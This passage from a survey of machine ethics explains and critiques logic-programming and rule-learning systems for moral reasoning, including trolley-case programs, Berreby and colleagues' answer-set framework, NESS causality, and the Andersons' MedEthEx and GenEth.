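The arrow means "if". If the agent redirects the train and people die, the men on the track survive and the deaths count as unintentional (`ni_kill`). If a human being stops the train and people die, the men survive and the deaths count as intentional killings (`i_kill`). A further rule rejects every ending that contains `i_kill`.

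Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that the program doesn't determine whether a killing is intentional, because the programmer has already specified it. They also objected that every new case needs a new program, and that the programs have no general account of causes and can't be used to compare moral theories.

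The objection is mostly right, but slightly overstated. The footbridge program does infer something. When Pereira and Saptawijaya put a heavy rock on the bridge next to the man, the program selected pushing the rock, because it inferred that a rock would stop the train without killing anyone. The condition for `i_kill`, that a human being stops the train, is also a reasonable test for using somebody as a means. But the test works only for footbridges, and the switch program has no test. Pereira and Saptawijaya reported that their results agreed with what most people say about the six cases. Since they had labelled the killings themselves, case by case, the agreement reflects their labels more than the program's reasoning.

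Pereira and Saptawijaya later removed the labels in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. Their program tests whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harm had not happened. Following Judea Pearl's method for counterfactual questions, it first looks for the background facts that explain what happened, then forces the harm to be false and checks whether the goal still follows.

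They test it on two bombers who both want to end a war. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, so the program contains a causal chain from the bombing to the deaths, the terror and then the end of the war. If the program sets the deaths to false, the war goes on. The deaths are therefore a means, and double effect forbids the bombing. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, but the explosion also kills civilians nearby. The war still ends without those deaths, so they are a side effect and the bombing is permissible. This is essentially the test HERA uses for means.

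A harder case is the loop, in which the side track leads back to the five and only the body of a man standing on it will stop the trolley. Under the counterfactual test, hitting him is a means to saving the five, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is more lenient. It distinguishes acting in order that a harm occur from acting because it will occur, and permits the second. Pereira and Saptawijaya encode this by checking whether anybody deliberately put the man on the track. Nobody did, so the program permits diverting the trolley, unless the agent also has to push him there. These are the verdicts Kamm wanted, although her distinction is about the agent's reasons, which the program does not represent. In 2007 they listed the loop among the cases that most people judge impermissible, but the later paper cites a study in which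 56% of respondents judged it permissible.

So the later program does infer whether a harm is a means, but Pereira and Saptawijaya still write a separate program for each story and specify which effect is wrong and what the goal is. In 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia published a longer French version of their framework, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*. They repeat their complaint about the 2007 program there but do not discuss the counterfactual test.

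### Rules, defaults and answer sets

An answer set program is a list of rules of the form `head :- body`, meaning that the head is true if everything in the body is. In a body, `not p` holds when the program has no way to derive p. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) explains that the program may then safely assume p to be false. A solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that satisfy all the rules and in which every fact is supported by at least one rule. A program may have several answer sets, one or none. The 2017 framework always produces exactly one, since nothing in its scenarios happens by chance.

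This use of `not` lets a programmer write default rules. For example, a program can conclude that a bird flies unless it can show that the bird is a penguin, and a new fact can overturn that conclusion. Berreby and colleagues think moral judgment works similarly, because an extenuating circumstance or a better alternative can change the verdict on an act. In all their moral theories, an action is permissible unless a rule shows that it is impermissible, so the program will tend to permit an action if the encoder leaves out a relevant fact.

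### The action model and the causal model

The framework runs four models in order. The action model simulates the scenario, the causal model traces consequences, the model of the good classifies events as good or bad, and the model of the right determines which actions are permissible.

The action model uses the event calculus, a formalism for saying which events happen when and which facts they start or end. Facts that can change over time, such as "the train is on section 2", are fluents. Events have fluents as preconditions and as effects. An action happens if its preconditions hold and the agent decides to perform it. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. One of the rules, again with the variables spelled out, is:

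```
holds(Sim, Fluent, Time) :-
                holds(Sim, Fluent, Time-1),
                not clipped(Sim, Fluent, Time-1),
                not nonInertial(Fluent), time(Time).
```

Within a simulation, a fluent that is true at one step stays true at the next unless an event at the first step ends it or it is one of the special fluents that last for only one step. The rule applies within each simulation because the program simulates each available action separately, from the same starting point.

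The output is a trace, a list of what happens and what is true at each time. In the 2015 trolley program, for example, the agent can either throw a switch or push an onlooker off a bridge in the same encoded scenario. Five workers are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and the train starts on section 0. If the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 at time 0, the train moves to section 1 and then to section 2, where it hits him at time 2. The crash kills him and stops the train.

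The published trace for the switch has a small error. The train moves forward on the main track at the same moment as the agent throws the switch, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. A step later it is only on the side track, and the error doesn't affect the verdict. But in another case, a wrong model of the physical events could easily produce a wrong verdict, even if the moral rules were good.

The causal model takes the trace and adds links:

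```
cons(Sim, Event, Time, Fluent) :- occurs(Sim, Event, Time),
                effect(Event, Fluent), holds(Sim, Fluent, Time+1).
cons(Sim, Fluent, Time, Event) :- occurs(Sim, Event, Time),
                prec(Fluent, Event), holds(Sim, Fluent, Time).
```

The upper rule makes a fluent a consequence of an event if the event happens, the fluent is one of its effects, and the fluent is true one step later. The lower rule makes an event a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions, the fluent is true, and the event happens. Another rule joins these links into chains. The push puts the onlooker on section 2, and his presence there is a precondition of the crash, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

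The rescue of the five is harder to capture because it consists of a crash not happening. The 2015 program therefore defines prevention separately. One event prevents a second event if it removes a condition that the second depended on, directly or through a chain, if all the other conditions were in place, and if the second event never occurs. The push leads to the crash with the onlooker, which prevents the crash with the five. A harm is therefore the means to the rescue, so double effect forbids the push. In the switch case, throwing the switch itself prevents the crash with the five, and the program permits it because the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue.

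The problem of closeness does not arise here because a single event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the train. It would arise, as in HERA, if the encoder split the crash into two events.

### The model of the good and the model of the right

Neither of the models so far contains any ethics. The model of the good adds some, using rights or values. For rights, the rule for bad events is:

```
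bad(Event, People, Right) :- effect(Event, involves(People)),
                effect(Event, neg(Right)), right(Right).
```

With respect to a right, an event that involves people is bad for them if it negates the right and good if it doesn't, so no such event is neutral. For values, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral if it does neither. To weigh an event, the program multiplies the number of people involved by a weight for their group and a weight for the right or value, then adds up the good and subtracts the bad. The encoder supplies the weights, and Berreby and colleagues admit that choosing them is not trivial.

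The model of the right contains eight theories. Here is the part of double effect that concerns means:

```
imp(dde2, Action) :- act(Action),
               cons(Sim, Action, _, Event1),
               cons(Sim, Event1, _, Event2),
               bad(Event1, _, _), good(Event2, _, _).
```

An action is impermissible if it has a bad consequence, Event1, that in turn has a good consequence, Event2. An underscore stands for a detail that makes no difference to the rule. The rule isn't tied to any particular action or scenario, which is the main advance over labels such as `i_kill`. It also replaces the condition about intention, since Berreby and colleagues hold that to use an event as a means is to intend it, so the encoder doesn't have to specify what the agent intends, as they would in HERA. The drawback is that a bystander who throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track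 gets the same verdict as one who wants to save the five.

### Three treatments for a disease

Berreby and colleagues test the framework on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease and gives one of them to 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Of its 50 cured patients, 30 recover only because they receive an organ from one of the 30 who died. The encoding includes this as a plain causal fact, that the deaths in the Gamma group have a positive impact on other patients. The doctor's aim is to cure, and all patients count equally. The program judges the treatments once with helpfulness as the only value and once with the right to life as the only right:

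| Theory | An action is impermissible if | Permitted (helpfulness) | Permitted (right to life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than that of another action | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | its total weight is negative | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | another action has a greater total weight | Gamma | Alpha |
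| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule whose instances have a negative total weight | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's end in itself | it causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | none | none |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, uses a bad event as a means, or has a negative total weight | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect rules out Alpha because it kills more people than it cures. It also rules out Gamma, the treatment with the best balance, because the deaths supply the organs. The program infers that Gamma uses people from the causal fact about the organs and the rule about means, so nobody had to encode that conclusion directly.

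Some of the other encodings are less convincing. The Kantian rule forbids any effect on people that the agent doesn't aim at, even if the effect isn't a means to anything. It also covers patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged, because being left unchanged is encoded as an event that involves them. Giving 100 patients a harmless pill that cured 99 and did nothing for the other would therefore break the rule. Berreby and colleagues say that their translation is only one of many possible.

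The rule-utilitarian verdict depends on which actions the encoder groups together. All three treatments count as instances of one rule, giving "uncertain cures", whose total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so all three are permissible. Alpha alone would total −5 and be impermissible. The program never compares the rule with a rival rule, although a rule utilitarian would want it to.

The printed code contains a naming error that the program's default would hide. The last condition of double effect refers to the principle `benefitsCosts`, but the rule that defines this principle uses the name `benCosts`. As printed, the condition would never apply. The program by default permits whatever it cannot show to be wrong, so double effect would permit Alpha under helpfulness. The published table lists Alpha as impermissible, so the code that produced it presumably used matching names.

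### Exchanging one model

The two columns of verdicts use the same events, causal links and eight theories but different models of the good, so any difference between them must come from the choice between helpfulness and the right to life. Four of the 24 verdicts change.

Act utilitarianism's choice changes most, from Gamma to Alpha. Under helpfulness, unchanged patients don't count, and the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. Under the right to life, every patient who isn't killed counts as a good outcome, including the 65 for whom Alpha did nothing. Alpha then scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, so the utilitarian doctor picks the treatment with the fewest deaths. The best choice would be to leave all 100 patients alone, for a score of 100, but the scenario has no such option. The example shows how much a utilitarian verdict can depend on the theory of the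 good, though people often argue about such verdicts as if the dispute were about utilitarianism itself.

An encoder can also replace the other models. In the French version, Berreby and colleagues suggest replacing the event simulator with a planning program, or the causal rules with a probabilistic method, as long as the output keeps the same format. They also found that their examples ran 8 to 14 times faster when the modules ran one after another instead of as one large program, because the solver can use the conclusions of earlier modules to limit the cases it considers in later ones. The French version also adds causal detail to the medical case by dividing the patients among six variants of the disease. Each treatment cures some variants and kills people with others, so the program derives the numbers of cured and dead instead of starting from them.

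The rules printed in 2017 don't define prevention, however. The medical case doesn't need a definition, because a cure is itself an event. In the switch case, the program would find one bad consequence and no good ones, so even the theory that forbids only purely harmful acts would forbid throwing the switch. To avoid this, whoever encodes the case would have to add an event for the rescue. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, from 2018, extends the event calculus to plans that include both actions and omissions, and distinguishes four types of causality between events.

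### Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

A team that includes Bourgne and Ganascia has since rebuilt the causal model. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue that poor treatment of causes is the main limitation of such programs. Many programs state that pulling a lever kills somebody, which makes pulling the lever look like shooting him. Others compare the world before and after and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the workers before the trolley arrived, such a program would attribute that death to the person at the switch.

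Programs that do model causes often use the but-for test, as HERA does, but this test fails when something else would also have been enough to bring about the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues replace it with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it.

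In the simplest case, where the outcome is a single fact l at time t′, an event e at an earlier time t is a direct cause if:

1. e makes l true;
2. l stays true from then until t′;
3. l was not already true at t.

If the outcome depends on a combination of facts, the program finds each minimal combination sufficient to produce it and the events that made those facts true. It then traces what triggered those events, back to the agents' actions or the initial state.

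In the running example, a lake supplies a village with drinking water. One factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicine. The plant that normally cleans the medicine factory's waste water has broken down, so either factory's discharge alone is enough to make the water unusable. Both factories start production at the same time. Neither counts as a cause of the harm under the but-for test, because the village would still have lost its water if only one of them had operated. Both count as causes under the NESS test, since each discharge belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to make the water unusable. The breakdown of the cleaning plant is also a cause.

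Now suppose that the loudspeaker factory starts first and the medicine factory a few hours later. The but-for test again finds no cause. The NESS test finds that only the loudspeaker factory caused the harm, because the lake was already over the limit when the other discharge arrived. In the program, this comes down to one condition:

```
initiated(Event, Fluent, Time) :-
                    apply(Event, Effects, Time), in(Effects, Fluent),
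                    not holds(Fluent, Time), fluent(Fluent).
```

An event initiates a fluent at a given time if the event takes effect then, the fluent is among its effects, and the fluent does not already hold. The 2017 causal rule lacks the last condition, `not holds(Fluent, Time)`, so it would also count the later discharge as a cause. By the NESS test, the crew in HERA's boat case also cause the death of the man they throw overboard, even though he would have drowned with the boat.

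Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their answer set program is sound, meaning that every event it reports as a cause meets the definition of a cause, and complete, meaning that it reports every event that meets the definition. The proof covers direct causes, causes further back in a chain, and causal relations between events, provided that the formula for the outcome is in a standard form without redundant parts. This guarantee is useful because a program with this many rules could easily depart from the definition in some odd case.

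Whether the definition is right is a matter of judgment, as another example shows. Three parallel switches control a circuit that can electrocute a person. Switch 1 is closed at the start. One person opens it while another closes switch 2, and a step later a third person closes switch 3 and a fourth turns on the power. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski counts the initial state of switch 1 as a cause, although that switch was open when the current began to flow. Sarmiento and colleagues count the closing of switches 2 and 3 and the turning on of the power. They considered leaving out switch 3, since switch 2 was closed before it, but decided that this would confuse causation with responsibility. Wright treats what caused an injury as a purely factual question, and leaves the question of which causes should make somebody liable to a later, partly political judgment.

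That division fits the framework well, since causes and blame belong to separate models, but it leaves much to be decided in the moral theories. The medicine factory released enough waste to ruin the lake, and the only reason it is not a cause is that someone else had already ruined it. A principle that forbids only causing harm would permit its discharge. The definition also assumes a deterministic world that changes in discrete steps, and it does not cover prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave to future work. In the switch case, their program can trace the death of the one worker back to the person who threw the switch, but not the survival of the five.

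## GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases

The frameworks described so far require someone to write the principle down, which is hard for W. D. Ross's prima facie duties because they have no ranking. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead give a program cases in which ethicists agree about the right action, and the program infers a rule that fits the verdicts. The idea comes from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one moves back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles.

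### MedEthEx

Their first program of this type, MedEthEx, gives advice on a single kind of dilemma, in which a health-care worker must either accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) score each action on three duties from biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the worker thinks the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if the refusal rests on something like a false rumour or an irrational fear.

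There can be no harm, some harm or severe harm at stake, and likewise for benefit, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
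| 2 | A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4 | Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because of depression | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column gives the right action's scores minus the other action's for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. In case 1, accepting scores far worse on nonmaleficence and beneficence but better on autonomy.

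MedEthEx learned from these cases that the worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forfeit a large benefit. The rule also gives the right answer in the other 14 cases.

No weighted sum of the duties could have done this. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 3 requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b > a. Case 1 requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible. In the ethicists' verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal works as a veto, but even a small harm overrides a less autonomous one. The Andersons' earlier program W.D., which used a weighted sum, could not have represented this pattern.

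All 18 verdicts follow from one short rule, and the training cases lie near its boundaries, so the 14 correct answers are less impressive than they sound. If all four training cases had involved fully autonomous refusals, the program would have learned only to accept refusals.

### How GenEth represents a dilemma

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. GenEth, a later program, starts with neither and builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define its parts as follows:

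- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. An integer records how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A duty is an obligation to minimise or maximise a feature. An integer records how far an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
- An action is a list of these duty values and nothing else.
- A case compares two actions and consists of the differences between their duty values. A positive case subtracts the worse action from the better one. A negative case does the reverse.
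- A principle is a test p(a₁, a₂), which is true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂.

Every principle has the same form:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δd₁ is the difference between the two actions on the first duty, and each v is a lower bound that the difference has to reach. Each bracket is a clause, and a₁ is preferable if it meets all the bounds in at least one clause.

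GenEth checks new cases for contradictions. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine, and a robot must decide whether to notify a nurse. The ethicist wants it to notify if the patient would lose a large benefit but not if the benefit is small. If the benefit scale runs only from −1 to 1, the two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts. The program then prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale. The medication reminder principle in Anderson and Anderson, *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, uses a benefit scale from −2 to 2, and a gain in benefit justifies notifying only if it is at least 3.

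The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. GenEth does this in four steps:

1. Start with one clause whose bounds are all as low as the scale allows, so that it covers every case, positive and negative.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves a positive case uncovered, add another clause with the lowest bounds and raise them until it covers no negative case but at least one of the remaining positive ones.
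4. Repeat until the clauses cover every positive case.

The program raises the bounds only as far as it must, so the principle also covers many cases that nobody has entered. Anderson and Anderson prefer this method to statistical ones because cases with agreed verdicts are scarce and people can read the result. If somebody questions a decision, the program can show the clause behind it and the training cases that the clause covers. IEAI's *METHAD*, a later project in Munich to build an adviser for doctors, tried several forms of reinforcement learning instead.

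### When should a car take over?

Anderson and Anderson's worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. The duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. There are six cases:

| Case | Situation | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | leave control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
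| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | A bale of hay is ahead, a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly, and the driver starts to brake | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
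| 6 | A person is ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

When the ethicist enters case 1, GenEth has only the first three duties, and the differences can range from −2 to 2. The starting clause has the bounds (−2, −2, −2), which cover both the positive case (0, 0, 2) and its negative (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case, so the first principle is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

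Case 2 contradicts this, since the right action now does worse on autonomy by 2. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds and needs two clauses:

(Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1) ∨ Δlane ≥ 1

In words, the principle is to respect the driver's autonomy unless the car is leaving its lane. Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm, but GenEth does not change the principle because it already gives the right verdict on that case.

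Case 4 has a bigger difference in harm than the scale allows, so the ethicist widens the scale. Its negative, in which the car leaves the driver in control, is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). The clause about autonomy would accept this, so GenEth adds a bound of −3 on harm to that clause. Case 4 itself still needs a clause, and the program finds one in the duty to prevent collisions. The principle now has three parts:

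Δlane ≥ 1
∨ (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1 ∧ Δharm prevention ≥ −3)
∨ Δcollision prevention ≥ 1

This principle gives the wrong answer in cases 5 and 6 if it is applied before the ethicist enters them. In case 5, taking control has a difference of 0 on both lane and collisions and −2 on autonomy, so it meets none of the clauses. Leaving control with the driver has the differences (0, 0, 2, −4, 0) and meets the second clause, which has no bound on speed. In case 6, leaving control with the driver has the differences (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). This also meets the second clause, because the last value, −2, is above the bound of −3, so the car lets the driver run the person over.

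In the cases given to GenEth, a difference in harm overrode autonomy only once, in case 4, where taking control was better by 4 at preventing harm. The program excluded that difference but no smaller one. Taking control in case 4 was also better by 1 at preventing collisions, and either difference could explain the verdict and separate the positive cases from the negative ones. A person would probably have chosen harm, but GenEth used collisions, so it had no clause under which preventing harm could by itself justify taking control.

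The encoding also matters in case 6. Anderson and Anderson give both actions 0 for preventing collisions, although the car is about to hit somebody, because they use that duty for damage to vehicles. If they had counted hitting a person as a collision, taking control would have met the third clause. But leaving control would still have met the second clause, which has no bound on collisions, so the principle would have preferred each action to the other.

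Adding cases 5 and 6 gives a principle with five clauses:

Δlane ≥ 1
∨ Δcollision prevention ≥ 1
∨ Δharm prevention ≥ 1
∨ (Δspeed ≥ 1 ∧ Δharm prevention ≥ −1)
∨ (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1 ∧ Δspeed ≥ −1 ∧ Δharm prevention ≥ −1)

The car now takes over in case 6 under the third clause and in case 5 under the fourth. The last clause, which protects the driver's autonomy, no longer supports leaving the driver in control in either case. The driver on the way to hospital keeps control, because taking over would score 2 lower on preventing harm and the fourth clause allows a loss of only 1.

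The new principle also has gaps. Case 5 is about a driver far above the speed limit, with a difference of 4, but the fourth clause requires a difference of only 1. The car would therefore also take control from a driver who is slightly too fast, whatever this does to the driver's autonomy. Now suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back. The first clause favors taking control and the third favors leaving it with the driver, so at best the principle treats hitting the pedestrian and avoiding the pedestrian as equally acceptable.

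Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. GenEth can suggest what kind of case to enter next. But they call the principle consistent in the sense that it makes no mistakes on its training cases, which was also true of the principle learned from four cases.

### The Ethical Turing Test

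Anderson and Anderson evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, adapted from a proposal by Colin Allen and others. An ethicist and the machine answer the same questions about what to do in a dilemma, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, including the project's own.

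They agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The project's ethicist agreed every time, and the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. All five agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

Without the project's ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. This is still far better than guessing between two actions, but about 60% of the questions used cases GenEth had learned from. It reproduces the verdicts on those cases by design, so those answers show only whether other ethicists share the project ethicist's verdicts. This matters because the method depends on consensus, but only the remaining 11 or so questions tested whether the principles extend to new cases. Two of those were about driving. One involved a driver slightly above the speed limit, and the other was the bale of hay without the vehicle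 behind.

Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to make the relevant features stand out more could raise the agreement. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier, because noticing which features matter is part of moral judgment and respondents would need to do less of it.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. In 2006 the Andersons had chosen biomedical ethics partly because its experts agreed more than those in other fields. By 2014 they described the treatment-refusal dilemma as ethically sensitive and less suitable for an autonomous system, but found the other three domains encouraging.

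People may also approve of a machine's moral judgments that have no explicit principle behind them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4 without knowing which were which, and they rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension. GenEth's advantage is that someone who disagrees with an answer can find the clause that produced it.

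### A robot in a care home

The Andersons also put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. They wrote in *Scientific American* that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes how this prototype handled medication. An overseer, such as a doctor, enters the time for a dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how many hours until that harm occurs, and the same information about the benefit. The program then adjusts the duty values as time passes. A missed painkiller may matter little at first and a lot three hours later, so the robot's best action can change even if the patient does nothing.

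A later version has six actions and seven duties. The slides for Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten things that the robot can perceive, among them a low battery, a refused dose, an ignored warning and a patient who has not moved for a long time. From these perceptions the program fills in a matrix of duty values. The slides give one example, in which three of the duties (minimising harm, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility) are 0 for every action. The other four are:

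| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient even though charging would be better for its readiness and looking for a task would do more good. In this situation, then, the principle puts the commitment to give a reminder ahead of readiness and doing good.

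To choose an action, the program sorts all six by comparing them in pairs. This works only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define such a relation, but the training doesn't guarantee it. The five-clause driving principle, for example, isn't transitive. If three actions differ only in how well they keep to the speed limit, with values of 0, 1 and 2, the principle treats 0 and 1 as a tie and 1 and 2 as a tie, but prefers 2 to 0. This causes no problem in the driving dilemma, which has only two actions, but a robot with six could end up with a ranking that depends on the order in which it compares them.

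The 2015 paper also describes an imagined full day's work for such a robot, named EthEl. It charges its battery, then goes round the residents of a care home offering help. A resident who is in the middle of a conversation puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, when he will soon be in pain without the medicine and ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse. The principle gives the robot reasons to act as well as to refrain, which Anderson and Anderson regard as an important advantage over systems that only check whether an action is acceptable. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, a 2018 journal article, covers a simulated and a physical version of the robot.

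### Experts, numbers and consensus

Someone has to choose the ethicists whose verdicts GenEth learns from. For MedEthEx, the verdicts came only from *Deciding for Others*, a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues said that the ethicist's views reflected a general consensus. This may well be right, but they didn't poll anyone to check.

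The Andersons' general answer is that ethicists agree more than people suppose. They say people discuss the difficult issues and forget the settled ones, much as disasters crowd good stories out of the news. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines shouldn't make the decision. This limit is sensible but can be hard to follow once a robot is at work. If a patient refuses a medicine and ethicists disagree about what to do, the robot will still either notify the nurse or not. The Andersons acknowledge that they would have to keep the robot out of that domain altogether.

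In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that people do not agree on a correct moral theory. Their robot also uses cases, but the cases come from several ethical frameworks.

Another difficulty is that the same ethicist supplies both the duty values and the verdict, and only the ethicist's judgment determines whether a harm is a 1 or a 2. If two verdicts conflict, the ethicist can always add a feature or widen a scale until they no longer do. The ethicist can therefore make almost any set of verdicts look principled, including a prejudiced one. Anderson and Anderson see an advantage in the same procedure, because it shows whether people disagree about which features matter, their degree, or their relative weight. This is useful when two ethicists encode the same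 case separately and compare the results, but a single ethicist's encoding can't reveal such disagreements.

MedEthEx reduces guesswork by asking health-care workers about the patient and converting the answers into duty values, using knowledge from ethicists. The worker still has to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is much of the moral difficulty.

Even a real consensus may be wrong. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* asks whether an AI system overseeing the Tuskegee study would have questioned it. In that study, which began in 1932, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The essay answers that the system would have needed "corrective vision", an ability to see that the world needs correcting. A program trained on the verdicts of the doctors in charge would have learned to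 let the study continue. The Andersons can reply that a new verdict can overturn a learned principle, but that verdict still has to come from a person who has already seen that the old ones were wrong.

### Learning answer set rules for a chatbot

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, combine this kind of learning with answer set programming. They want a customer-service chatbot to follow its company's code of ethics, but such codes use abstract terms like honesty and empathy, and no expert could specify in advance how these apply to every conversation. Their program starts with a few general rules, for example that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in sample requests and answers and labels each answer ethical or unethical. A learning tool named ILED turns these examples into further rules, one example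 at a time.

In the first example, a customer asks about a product, and the chatbot calls it a healthy way to lose weight without any evidence. The trainer labels this unethical. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical, which is as overgeneral as GenEth's first clause. The second example is an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, so the program adds a condition about evidence. In the third, the chatbot tells a customer that people get fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable. The program now has two rules:

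```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_SupportEvidence(V).
unethical(V) :- answer(V), spreadFalseBelief(V).
```

Under the learned rules, an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief. Dyoub and colleagues write that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is also unethical, but the rules don't forbid it. The program learned from the fourth label that exploiting emotions is acceptable when no false belief is involved. As with GenEth, a single verdict can determine how the program judges a class of cases the trainer may not have had in mind.

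The rules are easier to read than GenEth's lists of bounds, and a programmer can add them directly to the chatbot's other rules. But they do not allow for degrees, so an answer either spreads a false belief or doesn't. They also do not compare actions, so if every available answer breaks some rule, the program cannot pick the least bad one, a choice GenEth was built to make. Dyoub and colleagues say MedEthEx computes a weighted sum of duties, but that is true of W.D., not MedEthEx.

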